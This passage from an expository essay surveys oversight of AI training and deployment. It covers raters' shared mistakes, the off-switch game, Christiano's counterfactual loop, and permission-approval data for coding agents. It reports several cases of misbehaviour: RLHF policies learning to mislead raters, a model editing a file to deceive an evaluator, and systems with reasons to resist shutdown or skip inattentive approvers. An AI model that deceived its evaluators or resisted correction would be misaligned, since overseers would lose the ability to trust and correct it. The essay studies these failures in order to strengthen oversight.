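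The researchers then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the change. Training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic mistakes, as in the example of the 1,000 labels.

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple class of students, linear models with squared error. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, a supervisor with an average error of 5 produces a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. This could happen if the supervisor's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect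 labels. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 if it inherited only the small part and 2 + 4 if it inherited only the large part.

Li and Cai also show that no amount of unlabeled data can reveal whether training on a supervisor's labels will make the student better or worse than that supervisor. They construct two situations in which the student ends up better than a certain supervisor in one and worse in the other. Each supervisor gives the same labels in both, so the disagreements between supervisors are also the same. Only labels known to be correct can distinguish the two situations. The number needed can be modest, because choosing how much to trust each of five supervisors requires estimating at most four unknown quantities, however large the student is. The proofs don't cover fine-tuning a whole neural network, but it is still sound practice to spend some of the budget on items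 with known answers instead of comparing raters only with each other.

### When the test shares the mistake

A student model can look successful because its test data came from the same source as its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models, the students, on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested each student on the dataset it had learned from and on other datasets meant to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

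Gains on the original dataset often failed to carry over to other datasets. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points there but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset, probably because fine-tuning moved the student toward features peculiar to one dataset. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty for large changes to the student's internal representations during fine-tuning. In one case, this raised the gain on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 points to 4.41. The penalty didn't always work. Another student beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on its own dataset but did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

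The other datasets record other judges' preferences rather than the truth, so this test would also miss a mistake that everyone makes. But testing on labels from different raters, who worked under different instructions, takes little effort and can reveal habits peculiar to one group.

Training curves can be just as uninformative. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained policies by reinforcement learning on problems with definite answers and corrupted the answer key for a share of them. For Llama models on mathematics and Qwen models on graph problems, performance on new problems suffered once half or more of the key was wrong. Yet the Llama models' training reward rose in much the same way however much of the key was wrong, which suggests they fitted the wrong answers as readily as the right ones. Models that had learned a lot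 about a subject before this training tolerated errors better. A policy can therefore reach a high reward on wrong labels without any sign of trouble in its training curve, although an answer key isn't a human rater and few programs have raters who are wrong half the time.

### When a policy learns to win approval

So far we have assumed that the raters' mistakes stay fixed while the model learns. But training a policy on approval can cause new mistakes, because an answer that misleads the rater earns the same reward as a correct one. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this with policies that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the policies were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the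 programs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists this result with others in which training rewarded the wrong behavior because an evaluator misunderstood it. In one, a language model edited a file so that a simulated evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. In another, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

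The people in Wen and colleagues' study were short of time, so the effect may differ in size for experts with an hour per answer. But users spend only seconds on a thumbs-up, and OpenAI trained its flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on such ratings. According to the company's later account, users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers, whose judgments were a separate source of evidence, said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, which training on the thumbs data had also rewarded.

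### Comparing quick verdicts with slow ones

The most direct check is to have experts judge a random sample of the current policy's outputs with plenty of time, reference works and tools, and without seeing the ordinary raters' verdicts. Most programs that do this report how often the experts and raters agree. But to find out whether the model has learned the raters' mistakes, we need to look only at the items the raters got wrong, as Burns and colleagues did with their student models.

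Suppose that 400 outputs each have a verdict from an expert and a majority verdict from three ordinary raters. The majority removes many random slips, so most of the remaining mistakes should be systematic. If the raters are wrong on 48 of the outputs, the next step is to count how often the reward model sides with them:

- If it sides with the raters on about six of the 48, its mistakes are probably unrelated to theirs. A model that is wrong 12% of the time for its own reasons would do this by chance.
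- If it sides with them on 38, it makes the same mistakes. These may simply be hard items that mislead people and models alike.
- To separate these explanations, ask the same language model to judge the 48 outputs as it was before training on the labels. If it sided with the raters on 15 then and 38 now, the labels taught it most of those mistakes.

Experts make mistakes too. Casper and colleagues cite research in which people missed security flaws that AI coding assistants had introduced, and the summary checkers described earlier did poorly even with no time limit. Experts therefore need ways to establish the answer, such as running the code or finding the cited study, more than they need extra time.

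At the nurse practitioners' rate of 18 minutes per judgment, 400 judgments take 120 hours, so a program could start with 100. If the raters get 12 of those wrong, that is too few mistakes to measure copying accurately, but reading them may be enough to see what they have in common.

### Planting items with known answers

A random sample is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If one output in 1,000 cites an invented study, a random sample needs about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including one. A team that suspects a particular mistake can instead create examples of it.

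To do this, take a good answer and make a copy with one flaw, such as a wrong dose, an invented citation or a program that fails on empty files. Whoever inserts the flaw knows the correct verdict, like the operator in the vault example. Ordinary raters and the reward model then judge both versions. With 60 pairs of one kind, the rate at which raters prefer the flawed answer has a standard error of about six points at most. The combination of results shows whether more labels would help:

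| | Reward model prefers the sound answer | Reward model prefers the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the sound answer | No problem with this kind of flaw | The model hasn't learned something that raters know, so more labels should help |
| Raters prefer the flawed answer | The model has generalized beyond its raters, and more of their labels could undo this | More labels from these raters would reinforce the mistake |

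The bottom-left cell is easy to misread because the reward model there looks wrong when judged by held-out labels. A program might collect more labels to fix it, but that could make the model less accurate. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of student models often fell as they continued to train on a weak supervisor's labels.

Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so raters can do well on them and still miss natural flaws. It helps to base the planted flaws on mistakes that experts have found in the policy's own outputs. Raters may also learn to recognize planted flaws if they see too many. The main limitation is that planting covers only the mistakes someone has thought of, so a program still needs the random expert sample to discover others.

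### Tracking approval against later outcomes

Some answers have consequences that a program can detect. Code passes or fails tests written later, and a customer whose problem was supposedly solved may report it again. Comparing raters' initial approval with the outcome a month later shows whether approval becomes a less reliable sign of success as the policy improves.

Suppose users approve 70% of one version's answers, and 10% of those approved answers later fail. They approve 80% of the next version's answers, and 20% of those fail. Approval has risen by 10 points, but the share of answers that were approved and worked has risen only from 63% to 64%. If the share of approved answers that fail keeps rising from version to version, the policy may be learning to win approval, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Harder questions from users could also raise the failure rate, so the versions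 should answer the same mix of requests.

People act mostly on answers they approve, so the data contain few outcomes for rejected ones. If users reject blunt but correct answers, this comparison won't show it. Checking a random sample of the rejected answers, for example by running the rejected code, provides some of the missing outcomes.

### Keeping only the labels that raters get right

Developers who know where their raters go wrong can drop those items and train on the rest. This removes wrong labels but adds no correct ones, so it works only if the model generalizes correctly from items that people can judge to items that they can't. The remaining data can't ensure this, because a human simulator, which predicts what raters would say, fits it as well as a direct translator, which gives the model's own best answer.

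Burns and colleagues tested this kind of generalization by training models on correct labels for easy examples only. Chess models trained on easy puzzles also improved on much harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as a model with no such training, or slightly worse. Large models trained on easy examples of language tasks often did well across the full range of difficulty. Dropping bad labels is therefore a reasonable first step, but the hardest items need a separate test.

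Burns and colleagues also changed the training loss to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. This method also adds no evidence and relies on the student already having learned the right answer. A student that had learned the raters' mistake with confidence would become more confident in it. When the supervisor's verdict appeared in the prompt, the method recovered about 5% of the gap on average, and results varied widely between tasks.

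### Feedback after the outcome

Raters can judge an answer after seeing what it led to. A developer who approved a program on reading it may reject it after a week of use. The outcome is new evidence because the rater didn't have it when the answer was given and often couldn't have predicted it. These later labels count directly against a model that predicts first impressions, which is why Christiano and colleagues say that ground truth would put training in a better position.

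This approach assumes that the outcome depends enough on the answer for a rater to learn from it. Single outcomes can be noisy, since a patient may recover despite bad advice, but this noise averages out. The approach also assumes that the outcome arrives in time. In a program that retrains every week, a label that takes a month to collect is for an answer from a policy four versions old. Such labels can't replace fresh ones, but they can correct the reward model on older kinds of answers and show which instructions to raters need to change.

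The assumption most likely to fail with capable systems is that people see the outcome as it is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains that we can ask a model trained to predict a camera whether the camera will show a diamond, but not whether the diamond is there. A test result is only as informative as the test, and a coding agent with permission to edit the tests can make them pass. Additional sensors and independent inspections help. Christiano and colleagues recommend such precautions but don't want to rely on them against a system that is searching for plans that look good. In an ordinary program, the practical rule is to measure outcomes with something the policy can't alter.

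### Critiques that raters can verify

In assisted critique, another model points out possible flaws in an answer before the rater judges it. This gives the rater new evidence in the form of a specific claim, such as "line 14 divides by zero when the list is empty." A rater who would have missed the problem can often confirm it in a minute.

The rater from the opening section approves 90% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, so each label carries 0.09 bits about correctness. If a critic names the real flaw in half of the incorrect answers, and the rater always recognizes it as real, the rater approves only 30% of incorrect answers. If false objections also make the rater reject five more of every 100 correct answers, approval of those falls to 85%, and each label carries 0.24 bits. Asking more unaided raters wouldn't have the same effect if they all approved the same incorrect answers.

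The gain depends on raters being able to check the criticism. If they accept the critic's judgments without checking, their labels repeat those judgments and lose the independence described in the previous section. Researchers can test for this by planting false criticisms of sound answers. If raters reject 30% of sound answers after a false criticism and 10% without one, much of the apparent improvement may come from raters deferring to the critic.

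The critic must also find flaws that the policy's raters miss. A critic trained on their labels may have learned to overlook the same flaws. Planted flaws are a good test of this too. A critic from a different developer, or one trained on code execution or verified sources, is less likely to miss what the raters miss. Even a good critic doesn't solve the basic problem for the hardest cases. Christiano and colleagues consider a person who uses AI assistance to understand more of what is happening, and conclude that a model could learn to simulate the assisted person instead. Its answers would then be wrong only where that person's would be, which is a large improvement for most programs.

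### Modeling what raters believed

Lang and Forré propose keeping the ordinary labels but interpreting them differently. Their example is the simulated robot hand described earlier. If we know raters believed the hand was holding a ball, their positive feedback shows that they value grasping, so training should reward grasping instead of the movement they saw.

In their theory, a rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball, and each feature has a value to the rater:

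score = sum over features of ( how strongly the rater believes the feature is present × its value )

true value = sum over features of ( how strongly the feature is actually present × its value )

Suppose the only feature that matters is whether the hand is holding the ball, and a rater who believes with strength 0.9 that it is gives the clip 9 points. Grasping must then be worth 10 points. But the hand isn't holding the ball, so the clip's true value is 0. An ordinary reward model would learn from the same label that the clip is worth 9.

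The scores don't always determine the values. If raters always believe that a robot holding the ball is also being gentle with it, a high score could reflect either feature. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the raters' beliefs, across everything they have seen, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

The method adds evidence about raters instead of about answers. It assumes a lot, because someone has to know which features matter to raters, which of those are present, and which the raters believe are present. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of the raters' beliefs can be enough if it can represent everything that the true one can. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model. Their work is theoretical, and they haven't tested this preliminary proposal.

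Developers can try a crude version of this by asking raters what they think an answer does before asking whether they approve of it. Suppose a rater says that a program handles empty files and approves it, but a test shows that it crashes on them. The approval is evidence that the rater wants empty files handled, and the program belongs in the training data as a failure on that point. This method adds a question per item and works only for beliefs that someone can check.

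### Reading the answer from the model itself

If a model has learned to give the answer raters would give, its internal activations may still encode the correct one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' activations. Probes on the middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

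These models had learned to give right answers in one context and wrong answers in another, so a probe had a clear difference to find. Models that absorb a mistake from raters may never represent the right answer separately. Wen and colleagues found that a probing method worked on deliberately deceptive models but not on models that had learned to mislead people through RLHF. A probe also needs correct labels, at least for testing, so it can extend a set of known answers but can't replace it.

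## Acting on predicted approvals and corrections

While it works, a system can also predict whether a person would approve an action, and act on that prediction. This avoids waiting for the person's answer, but a wrong prediction can then lead to a deleted file or a bad trade instead of a wrong label. People must also be able to stop the system when it hasn't predicted that they would, and a system that predicts them well may have little incentive to allow this.

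### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, proposed an arrangement that he called a human in the counterfactual loop. Each time the system needs a person's approval:

1. Software flips a heavily biased coin. In Christiano's example, it comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions.
2. On heads, a person reviews the case and gives an answer, possibly long after the action.
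3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if it had come up heads, and acts on that prediction.
4. The predictor learns from the real answers as they arrive.

The person's answer only improves later predictions and never decides the case under review. Since no decision is waiting for the answer, the person can take an hour over it, and the system then predicts a careful judgment instead of a hurried one. Christiano suggested testing this by having people deliberate at length over some recorded decisions, then checking whether the system or a person deciding on the spot came closer to their verdicts.

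The system must not be able to predict the coin flip, or it could behave well only when a review is coming. If it can't predict the flip, the reviewed cases are a fair sample of all its decisions. Christiano calls training on such a sample counterfactual oversight, and argues that a system predicting well on the reviewed cases must also predict well on the rest. This is true on average, but a failure too rare to appear in the sample can still occur outside it.

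He gave two reasons for never reducing the consultation rate to zero. First, people who are never asked may forget how to judge, though one person could stay in practice with a few reviews a day while overseeing thousands of machines. Second, the predictor needs data. A capable predictor can learn a lot indirectly. For example, if a person asks it to be careful with some boxes, it can predict that they would object to dropping them. But it still needs some contact with its overseer to learn how that person judges its decisions, and a weak predictor may need frequent answers.

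Christiano argued that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake the person would have made too. The arrangement does nothing to prevent the second kind, which includes all the shared mistakes described in the previous section.

### What rare consultation costs

If the system makes one wrong prediction in 10,000 decisions and asks a person about one decision in 100,000, a review catches an error about once in a billion decisions. By then the system has acted on about 100,000 wrong predictions. A billion decisions take 12 days at a thousand a second. At a thousand a day, they take about 2,700 years, or 2.7 years if a thousand machines pool their reviews.

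| Chance of asking | Decisions for each error caught | Wrong predictions for each one caught | Reviews for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 billion | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The last column doesn't change, because the number of reviews needed to find an error depends only on how common errors are. Asking less often spreads the same reviews over more decisions, and the system makes more mistakes in the meantime. So if one correction fixes a mistake the system would otherwise repeat, it is better to ask often at first and less often later. The rate should go up again whenever the system or its work changes.

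To be 95% confident that fewer than one prediction in 10,000 is wrong, a program needs about 30,000 reviews without an error. At the rate in Christiano's example, one review per 100,000 decisions, that takes three billion decisions. Later review can't undo an irreversible mistake, so a system that could make one has to ask for approval before it acts.

### Finding the cases worth reviewing

Reviewing cases at random is slow because nearly every review confirms the prediction. Christiano asked whether a strong predictor's own output could show which cases people should review instead. In his example, a predictor gives equal weight to two explanations of the answers it has seen. Either they come from people judging real cases, or they come from a simulation whose designer will supply different answers in a few strategically chosen situations. The two explanations predict the same answers in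 almost every case, so ordinary reviews can't distinguish them, but a single answer in one of those situations would rule out the wrong one.

If we had access to both theories, we could pick the cases on which they disagree, as programs do with several reward models. But a strong predictor may be opaque and return only one number. If one theory implies that the person will certainly approve, the other implies that they certainly won't, and the predictor weights the two equally, its forecast is 50%. It would return the same forecast for a case on which people are evenly split.

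A partial solution is to ask a predictor that can answer conditional questions for the chance that a second reviewer approves, given that the first one did. If its original 50% forecast reflected doubt about which theory is correct, the forecast rises to 100%. If people are evenly split and answer independently, it stays at 50%. This works only if the predictor's answers are consistent with one another, and it fails if the predictor has already ruled out the correct theory. Someone also still has to find the few situations that matter, which may not have come up yet. Christiano left the question open. He considered errors in rarely reviewed situations a more fundamental problem than single catastrophic predictions, though he hoped that one method might eventually help with both.

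### What a near-constant "yes" can teach

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, receive many approvals from users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

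Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default.

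An approval given this way contains very little information. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous and that people reject 3% of the safe ones. At the testers' average catch rate, an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%, and late in a session only to 0.98%. A model that always predicts "yes" will match 97% of the answers, so that accuracy is no evidence that it can recognize danger. A better predictor would correctly predict that people approve most of the dangerous commands, and it would run those commands if it acted on its predictions.

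Standing permissions are even less informative than individual approvals. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers programs they have never seen. OpenAI also says that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

Anthropic's classifier avoids part of this problem by judging whether the user authorized an action instead of predicting whether the user would click to approve it. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. In Anthropic's first reported tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from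 about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases were also limited to actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up some proposed changes, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it gave too much weight to an earlier approval of something similar. More approvals would not necessarily correct these errors, because even many approvals provide little information about where the user's consent ends.

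Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so the answer to a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for a command that people approve 97% of the time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt the agent more often. An interruption is also informative because it shows that someone was paying attention, which a click on "approve" does not. But the absence of an interruption may only mean that nobody was watching.

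A developer could add Christiano's coin by sending an experienced reviewer a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed, along with the session's history and what happened afterwards. The reviewer would see far fewer cases than a user does and could spend longer on each, so their answers would be worth predicting.

### The off-switch game

So far the system has had no reason to avoid a person's correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models mathematically whether a system would accept a correction it didn't predict. The robot in the model aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act immediately, propose the action and let the person allow or stop it, or switch itself off.

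Suppose the action is worth +10 if it is good for the person and −20 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The person errs 5% of the time, stopping one good action in 20 and allowing one bad action in 20. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, the expected values are

act: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

defer: 0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 20(1 − p) = 10.5p − 1

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer | Switch off |
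|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −5.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 97.4% | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 0 |

Deferring is best when the robot puts the probability that the action is good between about 9.5% and 97.4%. Above that range, it expects to lose more from mistaken vetoes than it gains from correct ones. If the person never erred, deferring would be best unless the robot was certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational person, a robot always does better by deferring if it gives some chance to the action being good and some to its being bad.

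For a person who makes mistakes, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from deferring over the best alternative:

gain = σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, on average) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's answer depends strongly on what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot has less reason to defer to a completely predictable person, such as one who almost always switches it off. The same is true of someone who almost always clicks "approve". With the testers' 13.6% catch rate and a 3% rejection rate for good actions, deferring in the example above is best only when the probability that the action is good is between 64% and 90%. At the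 5% catch rate of long sessions, that range shrinks to 66% to 77%. A system therefore learns less from tired approvers and has more reason to act without them.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes two convenient assumptions, the normal distribution and the particular model of human error. It shows how the robot will choose for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and that the choice depends on only five statistics.

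Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if designers try to keep it deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this reason eventually stops applying. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and quotes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

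This argument is known as the problem of fully updated deference. A system that is uncertain about people's preferences may let them switch it off, because they know those preferences better than it does. But it could do better by staying on, learning what it can from them, and then acting on that knowledge. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it gains nothing by deferring. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

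This is harmless if the system ends up with the right picture of what people want. The essay's example is a system that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color, and is unsure only of the color. When people try to switch it off, it asks what their favorite color is. They say red, which is all the information it was looking for, so it makes red paperclips. The people objected to the paperclips themselves, but no answer they gave could change the system's belief that they wanted paperclips.

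Yudkowsky stresses that the system can stop asking while it is still uncertain. It stops when it expects that no further evidence will resolve its remaining uncertainty, and then takes the action that is best on average across the possibilities that remain. A system can calculate that it has nothing left to learn and still be wrong, as in the case of two reward models that both wrongly predict 99%.

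Russell gave several replies:

- The example depends on starting beliefs that rule out everything except a few kinds of office supplies. A system that starts with a broad range of possibilities should not become certain of something so wrong.
- While more information is available, the system will act cautiously and ask permission.
- Staying on to observe is itself an action. Unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the system has reason to ask about that too.
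- Small errors may not matter. If the system's final picture of human preferences gives people 99.9% of the value that the true one would, they are probably still much better off than without its help.

Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule someone can currently write down would give the system a picture far from what people value. Even a perfect rule would produce a system that does the right things without being corrected, which is different from accepting correction. If the programmers had made a mistake in the rule, the system wouldn't let them fix it. The essay concludes that Russell's replies hold unless the system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that people couldn't correct, in which case Yudkowsky's hold.

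Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that their model treats the person at the switch as the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It proves that if the person knows everything relevant that the system knows, there is a best joint strategy in which the system always defers. If the system knows everything relevant that the person knows, there is a best joint strategy in which it never defers.

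In their main example, each side knows half of what matters. A user wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
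| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Asking less often makes each request more informative, because the user then knows that the code is new and can allow it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0.

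Giving people more information can make a system defer to them less. In a variant of the game with three versions, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the whole number, the best strategy has the assistant run one kind of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, so both sides are better off by the game's measure. Garber and colleagues warn that this measure may not capture everything people want. They also assume that asking carries no penalty, that the person is rational and that both sides share the same goal.

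The counterfactual loop is an extreme case of their result about a better-informed system. A system that predicted every answer perfectly would get the same outcomes by acting on its predictions as by asking. It would then gain nothing from the answers, but people would still need them to check whether the predictions were as accurate as claimed.

### Learning from an answer without obeying it

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a system might not defer, both of which are reasons it might not value learning. In standard theory, free information never makes a decision worse on average, but this applies to an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer not to know, because evidence sometimes misleads. An agent that is unsure whether it will update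 correctly can also have reason to refuse free information. Real systems should have some such doubt, since exact updating takes an impractical amount of computation.

The other reason is that people sometimes give misleading answers. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob considers booking Alice a hotel. Rob thinks that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects her true preference, asking is worth 40.5. If e is the chance that her answer is misleading, asking is worth

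40.5 − 41e

Rob therefore does better to book without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%. Asking was worth only half a point to begin with, because he was already 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel.

One response is that Rob should ignore unreliable answers. Neth accepts this if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the system would defer when they got them wrong. If deference depends on the system's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

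Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A system that defers has to do what the person says, while a system that only learns can take the answer into account and still act against it. In the game with values of +10 and −20, suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good and the person says no. Since the person vetoes 5% of good actions and 95% of bad ones, the robot should now be 84% sure. Acting is still worth 5.2 on average, so a robot that was free to choose would go ahead. If the robot had started at 97.4%, the veto would have lowered its probability to 67%, where acting is worth zero on average. A robot that starts below 97.4% therefore stops because of what it learns from the veto, but one that starts above 97.4% stops only if something else makes it.

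### Correction as information and correction as authority

A correction can matter because it provides information or because the person has the right to decide. It becomes less informative as the system gets better at predicting people, but it keeps its authority, since the system has to stop whether or not the correction changes its estimate. Coyne's distinction between raters who provide evidence and raters whose decision settles the matter applies here too.

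When the robot rates an action as 99% likely to be good, deferring to people loses 0.3 points per decision by its own estimate. But the robot may be overconfident. If the actions it rates at 99% are really good only 90% of the time, deferring gains 1.45 points, so requiring it to defer is worthwhile if the chance of such overconfidence is above about 17%. If those actions are good only half of the time, deferring gains 9.25 points, and a 3% chance is enough. These chances depend on the robot's calibration, which the people responsible for it can measure with random reviews.

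People also have to review actions attentively. If they caught bad actions only as often as Anthropic's testers did, deferring to them would gain nothing when 90% of the actions were good. Requiring approval for every command therefore provides less control than it appears to, and people's authority is more useful on a few decisions that they have time to consider.

It's difficult to make a system respect authority through its goals alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an earlier attempt, from 2015, to adjust a robot's goals so that it would let people switch it off. At best, the robot became indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Developers can instead enforce some limits outside the agent. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. To run such an action, users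 have to leave automatic mode or enter the command themselves. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must go back to asking for permission.

A system in the counterfactual loop needs a similar limit, because in Christiano's design a real answer only trains the predictor. An instruction to stop should take effect immediately, without the system first predicting whether the person would still give it after careful thought. Christiano acknowledges that any form of oversight fails if the system can exclude the person and has an incentive to do so, so the system should not be able to change the stop control or the software that flips the coin.
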